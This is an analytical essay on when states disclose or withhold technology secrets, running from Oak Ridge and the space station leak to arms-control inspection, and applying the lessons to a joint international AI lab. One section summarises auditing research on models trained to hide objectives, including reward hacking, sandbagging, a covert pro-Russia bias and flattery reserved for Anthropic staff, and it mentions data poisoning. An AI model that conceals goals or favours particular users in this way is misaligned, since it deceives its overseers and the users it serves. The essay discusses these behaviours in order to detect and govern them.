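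The physicist Richard Feynman told the story in a 1975 talk, *Los Alamos from Below*. His colleague Emilio Segrè visited Oak Ridge and saw workers moving containers of uranium solution. He asked whether they would handle enriched uranium the same way, and learned that they would. According to Feynman, senior officers knew roughly how much uranium a bomb required and assumed that the plant was safe because it would never have that much in one place. They had been told part of the secret, but too little to recognize the danger, because they did not know that uranium in water can sustain a chain reaction in much smaller amounts.

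Los Alamos sent Feynman to inspect the plant. He found that Segrè had noticed large stacks of boxes in one room but had missed more boxes on the other side of the wall. Neutrons can pass through a wall, so two stores that looked safe separately could be dangerous together. A person responsible for only one room could have followed every instruction and still helped cause an accident.

Feynman needed permission to explain this to the plant's engineers. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, had told him to say, if the army objected, that Los Alamos could not take responsibility for the plant's safety unless the people there understood how the material worked. The officer in charge thought about it for a few minutes and agreed. Once the engineers knew the physics, they could redesign their own procedures, and Feynman did not have to foresee every mistake.

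Feynman was recalling these events three decades later, and he liked a good story, so the conversations may not have gone exactly as he told them. Groves confirms the policy of keeping workers uninformed, but not Feynman's account of the visit. The physical danger was real. *A Review of Criticality Accidents* (Los Alamos, 2000) describes an accident at Oak Ridge's Y-12 plant in June 1958, when enriched uranium solution accidentally collected in a drum and started a chain reaction, exposing eight workers to radiation. A failure of plant procedures, not wartime secrecy, caused that accident.

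If Feynman's account is broadly correct, secrecy was the main cause of the wartime danger. No supplier or contract was involved, and the experts agreed about the physics once somebody asked them. The need-to-know rule failed because the people deciding what workers needed to know did not understand the hazard. The workers needed to know how much uranium they could keep together and why water changed that amount, but they did not need to know how to build a bomb.

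### The leak on the space station

On the International Space Station, both main partners knew about a hazard but disagreed about how serious it was. Since 2019, air has been leaking from a small tunnel between Zvezda, a module that Russia built and operates, and a docking port for visiting spacecraft. Russian crew members found cracks and sealed some of them, but the leak continued.

In April 2024 the leak reached its highest rate until then, about 3.7 pounds (1.7 kilograms) of air a day. That September, NASA's inspector general, the agency's internal watchdog, reported in *NASA's Management of Risks to Sustaining ISS Operations through 2030* that NASA had raised the leak to the highest level on its risk scale. NASA and Roscosmos, the Russian space agency, were concentrating on the welds but had not found the underlying cause. They had also failed to agree on how bad the leak could get before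 it became unacceptable.

Bob Cabana, a former astronaut who chaired NASA's advisory committee on the station, explained the disagreement in November 2024. Russian engineers thought the cracks were probably metal fatigue caused by tiny vibrations. NASA's engineers suspected a combination of causes, including air pressure, mechanical stress, the properties of the metal and its exposure to space. The Russians considered it safe to keep using the tunnel and did not think it could realistically break apart. NASA worried that it might fail catastrophically.

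These explanations call for different precautions. If small vibrations are the main cause, the partners can try to reduce them and keep patching the cracks. If the metal has weakened for several reasons, sealing the visible cracks may not stop another part from failing suddenly. A lower leak rate would then be only weak evidence that the tunnel was safe.

The agencies took some precautions without first settling the dispute. The crew kept the hatch to the tunnel closed unless someone needed to use the tunnel. When Russian crew members opened it, the crew closed another hatch between the Russian and American parts of the station, so that a sudden failure would be less likely to endanger everyone. The partners could also seal the tunnel permanently, but they would lose a docking port.

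In June 2025, after further repairs, the pressure in the tunnel became steady. The repairs might have stopped the leak, or air from the rest of the station might have been seeping past the hatch and replacing the air the tunnel was still losing. A pressure gauge inside the tunnel could not by itself show which was happening, so NASA postponed a private crew's flight to the station while it investigated.

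Technical disagreement seems to have prolonged this hazard more than secrecy did. Neither the inspector general nor Cabana accused Roscosmos of hiding the cracks or refusing to supply data. But the division of responsibility made the disagreement harder to resolve. Russia operates the module and its crew members make the repairs, so NASA could close the hatch on its own side but could not take the tunnel out of use by itself.

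## Why states withhold technology and when they disclose it

The United States refused to give any F-35 partner the fighter's source code, yet the US Navy gave Germany its certification documents for the Triton drone. Both decisions may have been sensible, because the gains and risks of disclosure differ from one item to the next. A simple model shows what the choice depends on.

### A model of the choice

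Suppose a state can contribute an open component, a closed one, or nothing. An open component is worth V to the state, including the credit it earns and its benefit from a better finished product. The secret leaks with probability q, in which case the state loses L, so disclosure is worth V − qL on average. A closed component is worth C, which is usually less than V because partners can do less with it. Contributing nothing is worth N, which includes whatever the state could gain by building the product alone or joining another program.

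The state discloses when V − qL is greater than both C and N. For example, if V = 100, L = 300, q = 0.1, C = 80 and N = 40 (invented numbers), disclosure is worth 100 − 0.1 × 300 = 70. This is less than C, so the state keeps the part closed.

| Situation | Open | Closed | Nothing | The state's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 70 | 80 | 40 | Closed component |
| Leak probability halved | 85 | 80 | 40 | Open component |
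| Closed components banned | 70 | Not allowed | 40 | Open component |
| Ban, with N = 75 | 70 | Not allowed | 75 | No contribution |
| Ban, with N = 75 and leak probability halved | 85 | Not allowed | 75 | Open component |

The state discloses the part when the probability of a leak is below about 6.7%, because the expected loss is then less than the 20 it gains by disclosing it.

Banning closed components is a riskier way to get the same result. With N = 40, the state opens the part but ends up with 70 instead of 80. With N = 75, the state contributes nothing, and the program loses a component it could have used closed. Other members would struggle to tell these cases apart in advance, because a government that wants to keep its part closed has a reason to exaggerate how easily it could leave.

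V also depends on the program surviving. Dassault's chief executive worried about sharing know-how with a fighter program that governments might then cancel. Suppose cancellation has a probability of 20% and would eliminate the benefits whether the part was open or closed, while partners would still know any secret already disclosed. Even with the lower leak probability, disclosing is then worth 80 − 15 = 65 and keeping the part closed is worth 64, so the advantage of disclosing shrinks from 5 to 1.

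### What inspectors learn by accident

In the model, a state discloses everything or nothing, but in practice it can often choose how much to show. This choice is especially hard for arms control negotiators, because the inspectors may work for an enemy.

States seldom agree to limit their weapons, even when an agreement would save both sides money. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that the main obstacle is what inspectors would learn besides whether a state is complying. They consider fear of secret cheating a lesser obstacle, because a state can prove its compliance by letting inspectors in.

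In their model, one state might secretly arm while another monitors it. Let λ be the chance that one round of secret arming succeeds, in which case everyone finds out. Let τ be the chance that monitoring detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. The total chance of exposure in a round is then λ + τ(1 − λ). If exposed, the cheater loses its reward for keeping the agreement, which can be at most S, the total value that the agreement saves. Leaving aside the model's discount on future payoffs, cheating does not pay if

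[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ λG − k

where G is what the cheater gains if it arms successfully instead of being caught and punished, and k is the cost of trying. For example, if λ = 0.1, S = 50, G = 400 and k = 5, the right side is 35 and the left side is 5 + 45τ. Monitoring must therefore catch at least two-thirds of unfinished attempts. A larger prize for cheating would require closer monitoring.

Monitoring also has an upper limit, because the more inspectors see, the better their government can attack the other state or build weapons that defeat its defences. Beyond some point, that government would rather exploit what it knows than keep the agreement. If that point is τ = 0.8, the two states can agree on any level of monitoring between two-thirds and 0.8, but if it is τ = 0.5, no level satisfies both.

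Iraq had suspended its programs for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but continued to obstruct inspections. The office that had hidden the programs also protected Saddam Hussein, and he lived in some of the palaces that inspectors wanted to search. The United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Inspectors looking for weapons could therefore have learned how to get past his guards.

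Coe and Vaynman conclude that, without its security fears, Iraq would have accepted the most intrusive inspections and the 2003 war would not have happened. There is good evidence that these fears affected Iraq's behaviour, including recordings of Saddam and his officials discussing the danger from inspections. The claim about the war is much harder to establish, because Iraq planned to restart its programs once sanctions ended and American leaders might have found other reasons to invade.

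A state may also withhold information to hide a weakness. Between the world wars, the British Admiralty opposed inspections partly because its stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low. Britain had promised to help defend France against a German attack, and inspections would have shown France how poorly equipped Britain was to keep that promise. The great powers did manage to limit large warships, because spies could watch shipyards without anyone's permission.

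In the early 1980s, the United States proposed letting inspectors visit almost any missile-related site at any time. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually realized they could not accept such visits to their own sites either. The two countries banned land-based intermediate-range missiles in 1987 after agreeing on narrower inspections that could still deter cheating.

These cases support the argument that inspection can be too revealing, but they do not show how often this is the main reason agreements fail. Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races in these settings accounted for almost 40% of world military spending over the past two centuries. This share makes the cases important, but it does not show how much of the spending better inspection rules would have prevented.

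Partners in a technology program usually have less to fear from one another than Iraq had from the United States, but they face the same conflict when a component contains a secret close to the evidence an inspector needs. If the code that keeps an aircraft stable is mixed with the code that helps it evade missiles, a reviewer who reads the stability code may also learn how the aircraft evades missiles. A supplier that had kept the two in separate modules could show the reviewer more at less risk.

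### Giving secrets to an organization that can protect them

A government can reduce the chance of a leak by sharing its secret only with people who will protect it. Carnegie and Carson (2020) argue in *Secrets in Global Governance* that international organizations receive more secrets when they have strong confidentiality systems, which include secure storage, limits on staff access, and penalties for leaks. According to *Briefly Noted* (2021), a review of the book, almost half of the 106 organizations in Carnegie and Carson's data had some process for handling sensitive information.

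A government faces what has been called a "disclosure dilemma" when it has information that could prove a rival broke the rules, or clear its own name, but would suffer if everyone saw it. During the wars in the former Yugoslavia, Germany released aerial photographs showing evidence of mass graves. Bosnian Serbs then destroyed graves to get rid of the evidence.

Carnegie and Carson point out that a government that publishes only its conclusion often fails to convince others, because it usually has an interest in the outcome and has withheld the details that would make its claim believable. An engineer who receives only a summary of a component's test results has the same difficulty trusting it. An organization with a confidentiality system can instead receive the full evidence, have its specialists check it, and publish their findings without the sensitive details.

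The war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia adopted procedures to protect intelligence. The United States had been reluctant to supply classified evidence, but it used these procedures to provide information that helped the tribunal indict Slobodan Milošević and other leaders.

After the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear program in the early 1990s, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, began to accept intelligence that members had collected about one another. *The Disclosure Dilemma* (Carnegie and Carson, 2019) compared disclosures to the agency with the full set of nuclear proliferation cases. It found that after the agency strengthened its protections for shared intelligence, states shared more and there were fewer suspected nuclear facilities.

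It is hard to credit the confidentiality systems with all of this improvement, because the end of the Cold War also made governments more willing to cooperate. Carnegie and Carson themselves say it created the political opening for reforms at the IAEA and for the war crimes tribunals. States might have shared more intelligence in the 1990s even with weaker safeguards.

These two cases also differ from a joint technology program in what the state wants the recipient to find. A state that gives the IAEA intelligence about a rival wants the agency to find a violation, but a state that gives a safety authority its own design usually hopes the authority will find nothing wrong. Carnegie and Carson expect governments to withhold information that would incriminate themselves or their friends, however well an organization protects it. Good confidentiality may therefore persuade a state to disclose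 a sound component but be much less effective at getting it to disclose a dangerous one.

Trade disputes are a closer comparison, because governments often need to submit their own companies' secrets to defend themselves. When Brazil accused Canada in 1998 of unfairly subsidizing its aircraft industry, Canada withheld much of the information that could have helped its case. Carnegie and Carson report in *International Trade* (2020), a chapter on the World Trade Organization, that later reforms to protect such information led governments to provide more of it and increased trade in the industries concerned.

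The evidence from investment disputes is less clear. In *Foreign Direct Investment* (2020), Carnegie and Carson examined redactions in published reports from the World Bank's arbitration centre, along with individual cases, and again found that better safeguards led to more disclosure. But Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *The Social Cost of Secrecy in International Investment Arbitration* (2015) describes another team's finding that the centre's transparency reforms had not led to a general decline in secrecy. Changing written rules may have little effect if governments and companies keep behaving as before.

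A confidentiality system can be useful without being perfect. An official at one organization told Carnegie and Carson that its members expected a few states to hack into some of its systems. The members still used the systems because the protections kept the information from most other countries. In the invented example above, the organization would only have to reduce the leak probability from 10% to below 6.7%.

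Secret evidence also gives influence to whoever supplies it. The United States provides the most intelligence to the IAEA, and according to *Briefly Noted* this has led the agency to scrutinize Iran more than American allies such as Pakistan. The Carnegie Endowment (2012), an American think tank, reported that Russia worried the agency might act on bad information and give the United States cover to interfere in countries where Russia had interests. A safety authority that relied on one member's private warnings about another member's component could provoke similar suspicion, even if the warnings were correct.

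### When the audience assumes the worst

Partners can also press a supplier to disclose by treating its silence as a bad sign. Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) and Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) showed that a sceptical audience can force sellers to reveal what they know. The firm with the best news discloses it first, which makes the other firms' silence look worse (CLS Blue Sky Blog, *Silence is Safest*, 2018).

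Suppose four states supply parts worth 100, 75, 50 and 25. Only the supplier knows what its part is worth, and the program credits each supplier with its estimate of the part's value. If nobody discloses, every supplier is credited with the average, 62.5. The supplier of the best part therefore shows its test results to get 100. The average of the remaining three is then 50, so the supplier whose part is worth 75 discloses too. That lowers the average of the last two to 37.5, so the supplier whose part is worth 50 also discloses. The program can then identify the worst part without seeing its test results.

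Economists call this "unravelling". It happens only if the audience can trust the evidence, which is why *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* stresses the need for strong laws against fraud. A forged certificate, like those suspected at ITER, would let a supplier pass off a bad part as a good one. The audience must also know that the supplier has the information. When German officials lacked documents for the Euro Hawk, they could not assume that the contents were unfavourable, because some of the documents had never existed.

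*Discretionary Disclosure* (Verrecchia 1983) showed that unravelling can stop partway if disclosure is costly. Suppose each of the four suppliers faces the expected leak cost of 30 from the first example. The supplier of the best component still discloses, because 100 − 30 = 70 is more than the 62.5 it would get by staying silent. The next supplier would get 75 − 30 = 45 by disclosing and 50 by staying silent, so it stays silent. The program can no longer tell whether a silent supplier has a poor component or a good one with a valuable secret.

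If better protection reduces the expected loss from a leak to 15, the second supplier also discloses, because it gets 60 by disclosing and 50 by staying silent. The third stays silent, because it would get only 35 by disclosing and gets 37.5 by staying silent. Scepticism therefore leads to more disclosure when combined with confidentiality than it does alone.

This result shows why American officials were wrong to take Iraq's obstruction as evidence that it had weapons to hide. Similarly, when South Korea refused to reveal its shipbuilders' input costs in a trade dispute, the European Union could not tell whether it was concealing unfair subsidies or protecting its firms from competitors. South Korea would have had reason to refuse in either case.

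A safety authority can refuse to approve a component because the evidence is inadequate, without having to guess why the supplier withheld information or conclude that the component is dangerous. Keeping a component's details secret then makes it less valuable to the supplier, but a supplier that still considers disclosure too harmful may leave the program.

### Where the model can go wrong

Governments do not know the true probability of a leak, because they can count only the leaks they discover and competent spies try not to leave evidence. Suppose a government has noticed only half of past leaks and so thinks the probability is 5% when it is really 10%. It values disclosure at 85 and opens the component, although disclosure is worth only 70. A suspicious government could make the opposite mistake and keep a component closed because it believes in leaks that never happened.

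Carnegie and Carson found that the organizations they studied rarely leaked, but this finding warrants caution because they relied partly on interviews with people who worked with the organizations' safeguards. These people know how the safeguards operate, but they may not know about a successful theft, and they have some reason to defend their organization's reputation.

The size of the loss can be just as uncertain, because a state may not realize what others can learn from its component. An engineer might release a record of a radar's power use believing it harmless, but a specialist could use it to work out how often the radar can transmit at full strength. Combining the record with a partner's test data could reveal more than either source alone. The United States had a similar experience in 1962, when it publicized intelligence about Soviet missiles in Cuba. A CIA assessment the next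 year concluded that the disclosures had damaged its ability to collect intelligence.

A government that is unsure how much it would lose by disclosing a component has a reason to wait, because it can share the component later but cannot take back what its partners have learned. It may therefore withhold the component even when its best estimate is that disclosure would be slightly better. Sharing a less sensitive component first could help it learn how well the program protects secrets.

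The model also treats the state as a single decision-maker, although the ministry that holds a secret may value it differently from the government as a whole. The ministry would take much of the blame for a leak, while other departments might get most of the benefits of cooperation. If the ministry counts the loss as 600 instead of 300, then even with a leak probability of 5% it values disclosure at 70 and prefers to keep the part closed, while the government would prefer to open it.

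Something like this happened in the Soviet Union during the missile negotiations. According to Coe and Vaynman, who draw on memoirs and accounts of Politburo meetings, political leaders decided that the military's objections to inspection had more to do with bureaucracy and incompetence than with protecting Soviet power. They thought inspections might embarrass the generals but would barely affect the military balance, and they accepted inspections that the Soviet Union had long opposed. But a ministry may also be reluctant because it sees a real danger that politicians underestimate.

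A change of leadership can alter these judgements even if the technology stays the same. In a later book, Vaynman (2026) argues that uncertainty caused by political changes such as leadership transitions can make arms control possible. Rivals that relied on informal understandings may add a lightly monitored agreement as a precaution, while those that expected deception may take a chance on an agreement with intensive inspections. A later government might therefore open a component that the state refused to open when it joined a program, or withdraw access that an earlier government had promised.

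## What states would bring to a joint AI lab and what a safety check needs to see

A state in a joint AI lab would have to choose between open and closed contributions, as partners in fighter programs do. But much of what it could contribute would not remain a separate object after delivery, as a radar or a magnet does. Proposals for such labs also differ on how much members should see of one another's work.

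### What the proposals say about secrecy

The strictest plan, *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023), proposes making one laboratory the only place in the world where anyone could legally develop advanced AI. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI that can do most of the valuable work people do.) The laboratory's sensitive systems would not connect to outside networks. Scientists would work in separate compartments, accept monitoring of their private lives, and risk prison for revealing classified information. Many countries could join, but few would take part in the most advanced research.

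This plan would require the lab's research to be vetted before it is shared, even with researchers from member countries. Hausenloy and colleagues worried that safety research could itself be dangerous. For example, the lab might find a way to get the same ability from a smaller, more predictable model, and someone could then use the technique to make the largest models much more powerful. *Taking control* (2023), a policy paper that also calls for MAGIC, proposes similar precautions, including security clearances and strict access rules.

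Other proposals are modeled on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving leading researchers ample resources and freedom to choose their own work. An earlier report from the International Center for Future Generations recommended an "adaptive approach to open source", which presumably means publishing some models and withholding others.

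Supporters of an "Airbus for AI" want more openness. Public AI (2025) proposed an international lab, run jointly by governments and companies, with open infrastructure. An opinion article in the Taipei Times (2025) said that such a lab should make its basic models free to everyone. Members would then have no reason to hide the finished model from one another, though they might still want to hide the data and methods they supplied.

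In *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) take a position between these two. They want middle powers to pool computing, data and researchers. The founding agreement would protect what members already owned and let them share what they developed together, including industrial secrets. ITER similarly distinguishes between background and generated property. But AI companies rely mainly on trade secrets rather than patents, which have to describe the invention publicly. A member that shared a secret training method could therefore lose most of the method's protection.

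The most detailed plan of 2026 follows Intelsat, the international organization that set up a global satellite network. Forethought, a research organization, argued in *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) that Intelsat was a neglected precedent because AGI would probably have mainly commercial uses. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) adds a draft treaty. The project would have nine founding members, and the United States would hold 52% of the votes. Members could contribute money, goods or services, and the project would hire one or more companies to develop the AI.

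Forethought proposes encrypting the finished model and giving each founding member a part of it, if this is technically feasible. Nobody could decrypt the model unless two-thirds of the founding members (six of the nine) agreed. The leaders of every founding member could also shut down the project's data centres. These measures are meant mainly to stop the United States from seizing the model. They don't determine what a member would have to reveal about the data or methods it had supplied. Forethought calls the plan a work in progress and expects many of its details to be wrong.

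A joint lab's membership would affect how much secrecy it needed. Forethought chose five of the founding countries for its proposed lab partly because they already share intelligence. *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) proposes a lab backed by two rivals, which would have far more to hide from each other. *A Joint International AI Lab* (Cass-Beggs, da Mota and Reddy, 2025) uses laboratories that handle the most dangerous germs as a model for the AI lab's operating rules.

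### The case for compartments and the case for openness

A thief can steal a valuable training method by memorizing it. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a report from the research organization RAND (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), notes that better methods halved the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, someone who stole two years' worth of methods would need only about an eighth as much computing, after three halvings.

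Model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, are easier to guard than methods because they form a large file that a lab can keep on a few protected machines. Methods are spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore recommend progressively stricter compartments, so that fewer people know a whole method. Their highest levels of protection include shielded rooms, government vetting, and limits on researchers' travel and communication. They warn that these measures would probably disrupt daily work more than guarding the weights would.

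This is a reasonable case for compartments, but it relies on a literature review and the judgement of 20 experts, not on a count of thefts that compartments prevented. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also take no position on which methods a lab should protect.

The case for openness is also strong. Hausenloy and colleagues concede that centralizing and suppressing safety research could slow it, and that several groups with different approaches would probably make faster progress. Members may also distrust a model if they cannot find out how the lab made it. Compartments can also hide a hazard from the people handling it, as they reportedly did at Oak Ridge.

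If a lab divides its staff into compartments by task, people from several countries can work in the same compartment and check one another's work. Dividing them by nationality better protects each state's know-how, but then no one from another country can judge it. The risk of theft is a reason to limit how many people know a secret, but a much weaker reason to exclude a small multinational safety team, which would add only a few people.

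### What each contribution could hide

A member could bring at least five kinds of component. The table's last column is inference, because no joint lab has had to apply such a standard.

| National component | What the owner fears to reveal | What could make it unsafe | Least evidence likely to settle the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | Security systems, hardware weaknesses, other work on the same machines | The host alters the model or secretly trains another | A record, open to independent checks, of what ran and what came out |
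| Training data | State, commercial or personal secrets | Dangerous knowledge, or documents planted to change the model's behaviour | A search of the whole dataset, and proof that the lab used that version |
| Training methods | Know-how that rivals could reuse | The method rewards bad behaviour or teaches the model to hide it | The examples and scoring rules, without the techniques that only save computing |
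| Model weights | A working copy of the model and clues to how its owner made it | Dangerous abilities or a hidden objective | Thorough tests of the exact version, and its training history |
| Secret weapons and cyber tests | Weapons knowledge, weak points in national defences | A poor test passes a dangerous model | Results, and proof that the test catches models known to be dangerous |

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) point out in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* that an inspector who came to count chips could also learn about their vulnerabilities and the building's security. But Abecassis and colleagues warn that a foreign provider could manipulate a model's behaviour or cut off access to the computers, and a member state that hosted the lab's training would have the physical access to do the same. The safety authority would therefore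 need to know that the machines ran the agreed program, but it probably wouldn't need the building's plans.

Training data can be dangerous even if all of it is accurate. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) stress in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* that a biological model's abilities, including dangerous ones, depend closely on the type of data it is trained on. Someone might also plant material in a dataset, and researchers found in 2025 that a small number of training documents can alter a model's behaviour.

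This makes checking only a sample risky. If a dataset of 10 million documents contains 100 harmful ones, a reviewer who reads 10,000 documents chosen at random has about a 90% chance of missing all 100. The authority would therefore need to search the whole dataset, probably by computer, and then confirm that the lab had trained on the same version.

A state might prefer never to hand over its data. Abecassis and colleagues suggest federated learning, in which each state trains on its own data at home and sends its partners only the resulting model changes. They cite a Franco-British project as evidence that countries can already do this. Federated learning would make a dataset a closed component, because partners would receive the model changes it produced without seeing the data.

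The safety authority might be able to see part of a training method. Suppose a member supplies a procedure that scores a model's answers by how much reviewers like them. The authority would need to know the scoring rule, since the model could learn to give flattering answers instead of true ones. It would have less need to know how the member kept thousands of chips working efficiently. But a technique that saves computing can also change what a model learns, so the authority would have to test any claim that a hidden technique only reduced the computing needed.

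A member might also bring the weights of a model it had already trained. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, stolen weights give a thief a model that works at once, while a stolen method can improve many later models if the thief has the computers and engineers to use it. Weights can also reveal some of the methods behind them. The safety authority's test results would apply only to the version tested, since further training can change how a model behaves.

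A state may guard its tests for dangerous abilities even more closely than its models. To measure whether an AI could help attack a country's power grid, for instance, testers may need detailed knowledge of that grid. The testing technique can be valuable too. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling a language model to "think step by step", which greatly improved performance on many tasks. A partner that learned a similar new technique could use it to improve its own models' performance. A precise test of a dangerous ability could also help someone build a model with that ability by showing them whether they were making progress.

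Keeping test questions secret also helps safety, because a model that has seen them in training may get a score that doesn't reflect its ability. Thurnherr (2025) proposes that the British and American AI safety institutes share some categories of information with their foreign counterparts, withhold others, and decide on the rest case by case. A joint lab could sort its tests the same way. Its safety authority would still need evidence that a secret test worked, perhaps from trying it on models known to have the dangerous ability and models known to lack it.

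### Why a lab cannot unplug a member's data

Engineers could repair ITER's misshapen vessel sectors one at a time, and mechanics can replace a fighter's faulty radar. Training data and methods cannot be individually repaired or replaced in this way because they are not separate parts of a finished AI model.

Training shows why. A computer gives the model some examples, measures its errors, and changes the weights slightly to reduce them. In the simplest form of training, each step is

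new weights = old weights − η × g

where g describes how the error would change if each weight increased a little, and η is a small number that sets the size of the step. The computer repeats this a huge number of times. Data from every member changes the same weights, and each change depends on those before it. In general, no group of weights belongs to one member's data.

The lab could reliably determine the effect of a member's data only by training the model again without that data. Abecassis and colleagues put the cost of a leading training run at about $480 million in 2025 and projected $1.1 billion for 2026, though they caution that such estimates are unreliable. If five members supplied data, leaving out each one in turn would take five more runs, which would cost over $5 billion at the 2026 projection. Testing every combination of members would take 31 runs, including the original.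 Experiments on small models would cost much less, but a large model might respond differently to the same data.

Methods merge into the model in the same way. If training with one member's scoring procedure led the model to deceive its users, deleting the procedure afterwards would not make the model honest. More training might correct the deception, or might only make it appear less often in tests.

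Some contributions stay separate from the model. The lab can stop using a member's data centre, for example, and secret tests stay outside the model as long as nobody trains on them. A member might also supply an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to an existing model. If the lab keeps the original model, it can compare behaviour with and without the adapter. Once the lab merges the two and continues training, it can no longer isolate the adapter's effect this way.

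The best time to examine data and methods is therefore before they enter the model. The lab can also save a copy of the weights before adding each contribution, but returning to an old copy means losing all the training done since.

### Searching a finished model for a hidden objective

If a lab cannot remove a suspect contribution, it can still look for the contribution's effects. In 2025 Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue an objective and conceal it. The objective involved reward hacking, or exploiting flaws in how training scores a model's answers. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the objective, and three discovered it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

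That result is encouraging, but four teams and one model are too few to show which kinds of access help most. Human teams also cannot repeat the exercise once they know the answer. Later in 2025, another group had AI agents investigate the same model in place of human teams. Investigators did worse in a different test. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) reports that a team trying to tell which of five models were hiding their abilities classified only one correctly at first, and two after it was allowed to train the models.

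Sheshadri and colleagues built a much larger test. They taught models 14 hidden behaviours, using two methods to instil each behaviour and two to train the models not to confess it, which produced 56 models. One of the behaviours was a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions. A joint lab would have particular reason to fear such a bias, and Forethought's draft treaty calls for rules to prevent an AI from being loyal to any single country.

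An AI agent investigated each model by chatting with it, usually with one additional tool. It could then make ten guesses about the hidden behaviour and succeeded if any of them was right. The agent made 16 attempts on each model with each tool.

It succeeded in 35.5% of its attempts with chat alone and 58% with the best tool. That tool used a second AI to write the openings of many different texts, which the model under investigation then continued. The continuations sometimes revealed things the model had learned to hide in conversation.

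Tools that examined or altered the model's internal activity were less useful. They raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models to investigate, but slightly lowered it on models with the stronger training against confession. One tool, meant to make models more honest, often made them admit to faults they did not have. The agent wasted time on these false leads, and its overall success rate fell to 22.3%.

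How a model had learned its behaviour also mattered greatly. The hardest models had learned from example conversations and then received the stronger training against confession. The agent's average success rate on these was 22.2%, and no tool improved on chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. If a member supplied a method that taught concealment this well, an authority with full access to the weights could still miss the hidden behaviour.

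Another hidden behaviour shows how a model might favour one partner. The model gave only positive feedback to researchers from the AI company Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. The agent rarely discovered this through chat alone. Another tool made the model write the user's side of a conversation, and the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. This clue helped the agent identify the behaviour in 15 of 16 attempts on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another, both of which had received the weaker training against confession.

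The percentages would not carry over directly to a joint lab. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and a stronger one would probably find more. But Sheshadri and colleagues added one behaviour to each model through brief extra training, which may leave clearer traces than a behaviour that develops gradually. All the main results also come from versions of a single model, Llama 3.3 70B.

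The agent did not have the models' training data, so the test shows how often an investigator can fail without that data, but not how much reading it would help. If a member withheld its training data and offered only the finished model for testing, the authority would have good reason to ask for more.

### Which safety work rivals can share

Some kinds of safety work reveal much less than others. Bucknall and colleagues considered four risks of working on AI safety with a rival country. The research could make AI more powerful everywhere, help the rival catch up, expose other national secrets, or let the rival do damage, for instance by hiding a backdoor (a secret way around a system's protections) in software that both countries use.

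They judged that rivals could cooperate more easily on shared safety procedures and ways to verify claims about AI than on infrastructure or tests of models.

Verification can be fairly safe because it starts from a claim a state has already made. For example, a state might declare how much computing it used to train a model, and an inspector would only have to confirm the figure. Bucknall and colleagues compare this with the Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly over one another's territory with approved sensors of a fixed resolution. Developing the verification equipment could still expose secrets about chips, and a rival might build in a flaw that let it fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the equipment in public and paying people to find such flaws.

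Confirming a state's claim does not always show that its contribution is safe. A state could prove that it had trained a model on a particular dataset, but if nobody else had examined the data, partners would still not know whether the data was safe. In its declaration, the state would have to describe the data in enough detail for partners to judge this.

Shared procedures mostly record what all sides already know. Countries could agree on what counts as an AI incident, or on a standard for protecting model weights, without revealing their own security systems. The United States set a precedent for sharing safety technology itself in the early 1960s, when it gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent unauthorized nuclear detonations. Both countries benefited from avoiding an accident, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets.

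Shared infrastructure is riskier because a computer that can run safety research can also train a dangerous model. General testing software reveals much less, and countries could use the same software while keeping their test questions secret. The risk of a joint test depends on its subject. Two countries can compare how often their models give false or biased answers without revealing much, but a joint test of cyberattacks could reveal what each knows about attack and defence. Partners may also need privileged access to the model they are testing, which gives them a chance to tamper with it.

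These judgements rest on reasoning rather than measurements of what past cooperation leaked. Bucknall and colleagues were also writing about joint research by rivals such as the United States and China, and close allies in a joint lab could probably share more. But the lab could not limit itself to subjects that are easy to cooperate on, because it might need the results of weapons and cyber tests to decide whether it could safely release a model. A state could run its secret test alone and report only the score, but its partners might not believe it, since that state would have its own interest in the release.

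## Ways to inspect a part without taking its design

Partners who doubt a state's report of its own secret test may be able to check it without seeing the test. Military aviation, chemical disarmament and nuclear arms control all have ways to check a claim about an object while its owner keeps the details secret. Computer scientists have built similar methods for AI.

### Accepting another country's certificate

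The easiest method is to let the contributing state inspect its own part and then rely on its certificate. ITER's inspectors travel to the factories, but a military airworthiness authority can often avoid the trip by examining the other country's authority instead of its aircraft, a process called recognition. In 2015 the four Eurofighter countries set out to recognize one another's authorities simultaneously.

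*EMAD R* (2025), a guide from the MAWA Forum of Europe's military airworthiness authorities, describes the procedure. The authority under examination first answers a long set of questions about its legal powers, rules and organization. Depending on what the partner needs, it may also explain how it inspects aircraft, oversees factories and certifies designs. It has to support each answer with evidence, because the partner learns very little from a simple "yes".

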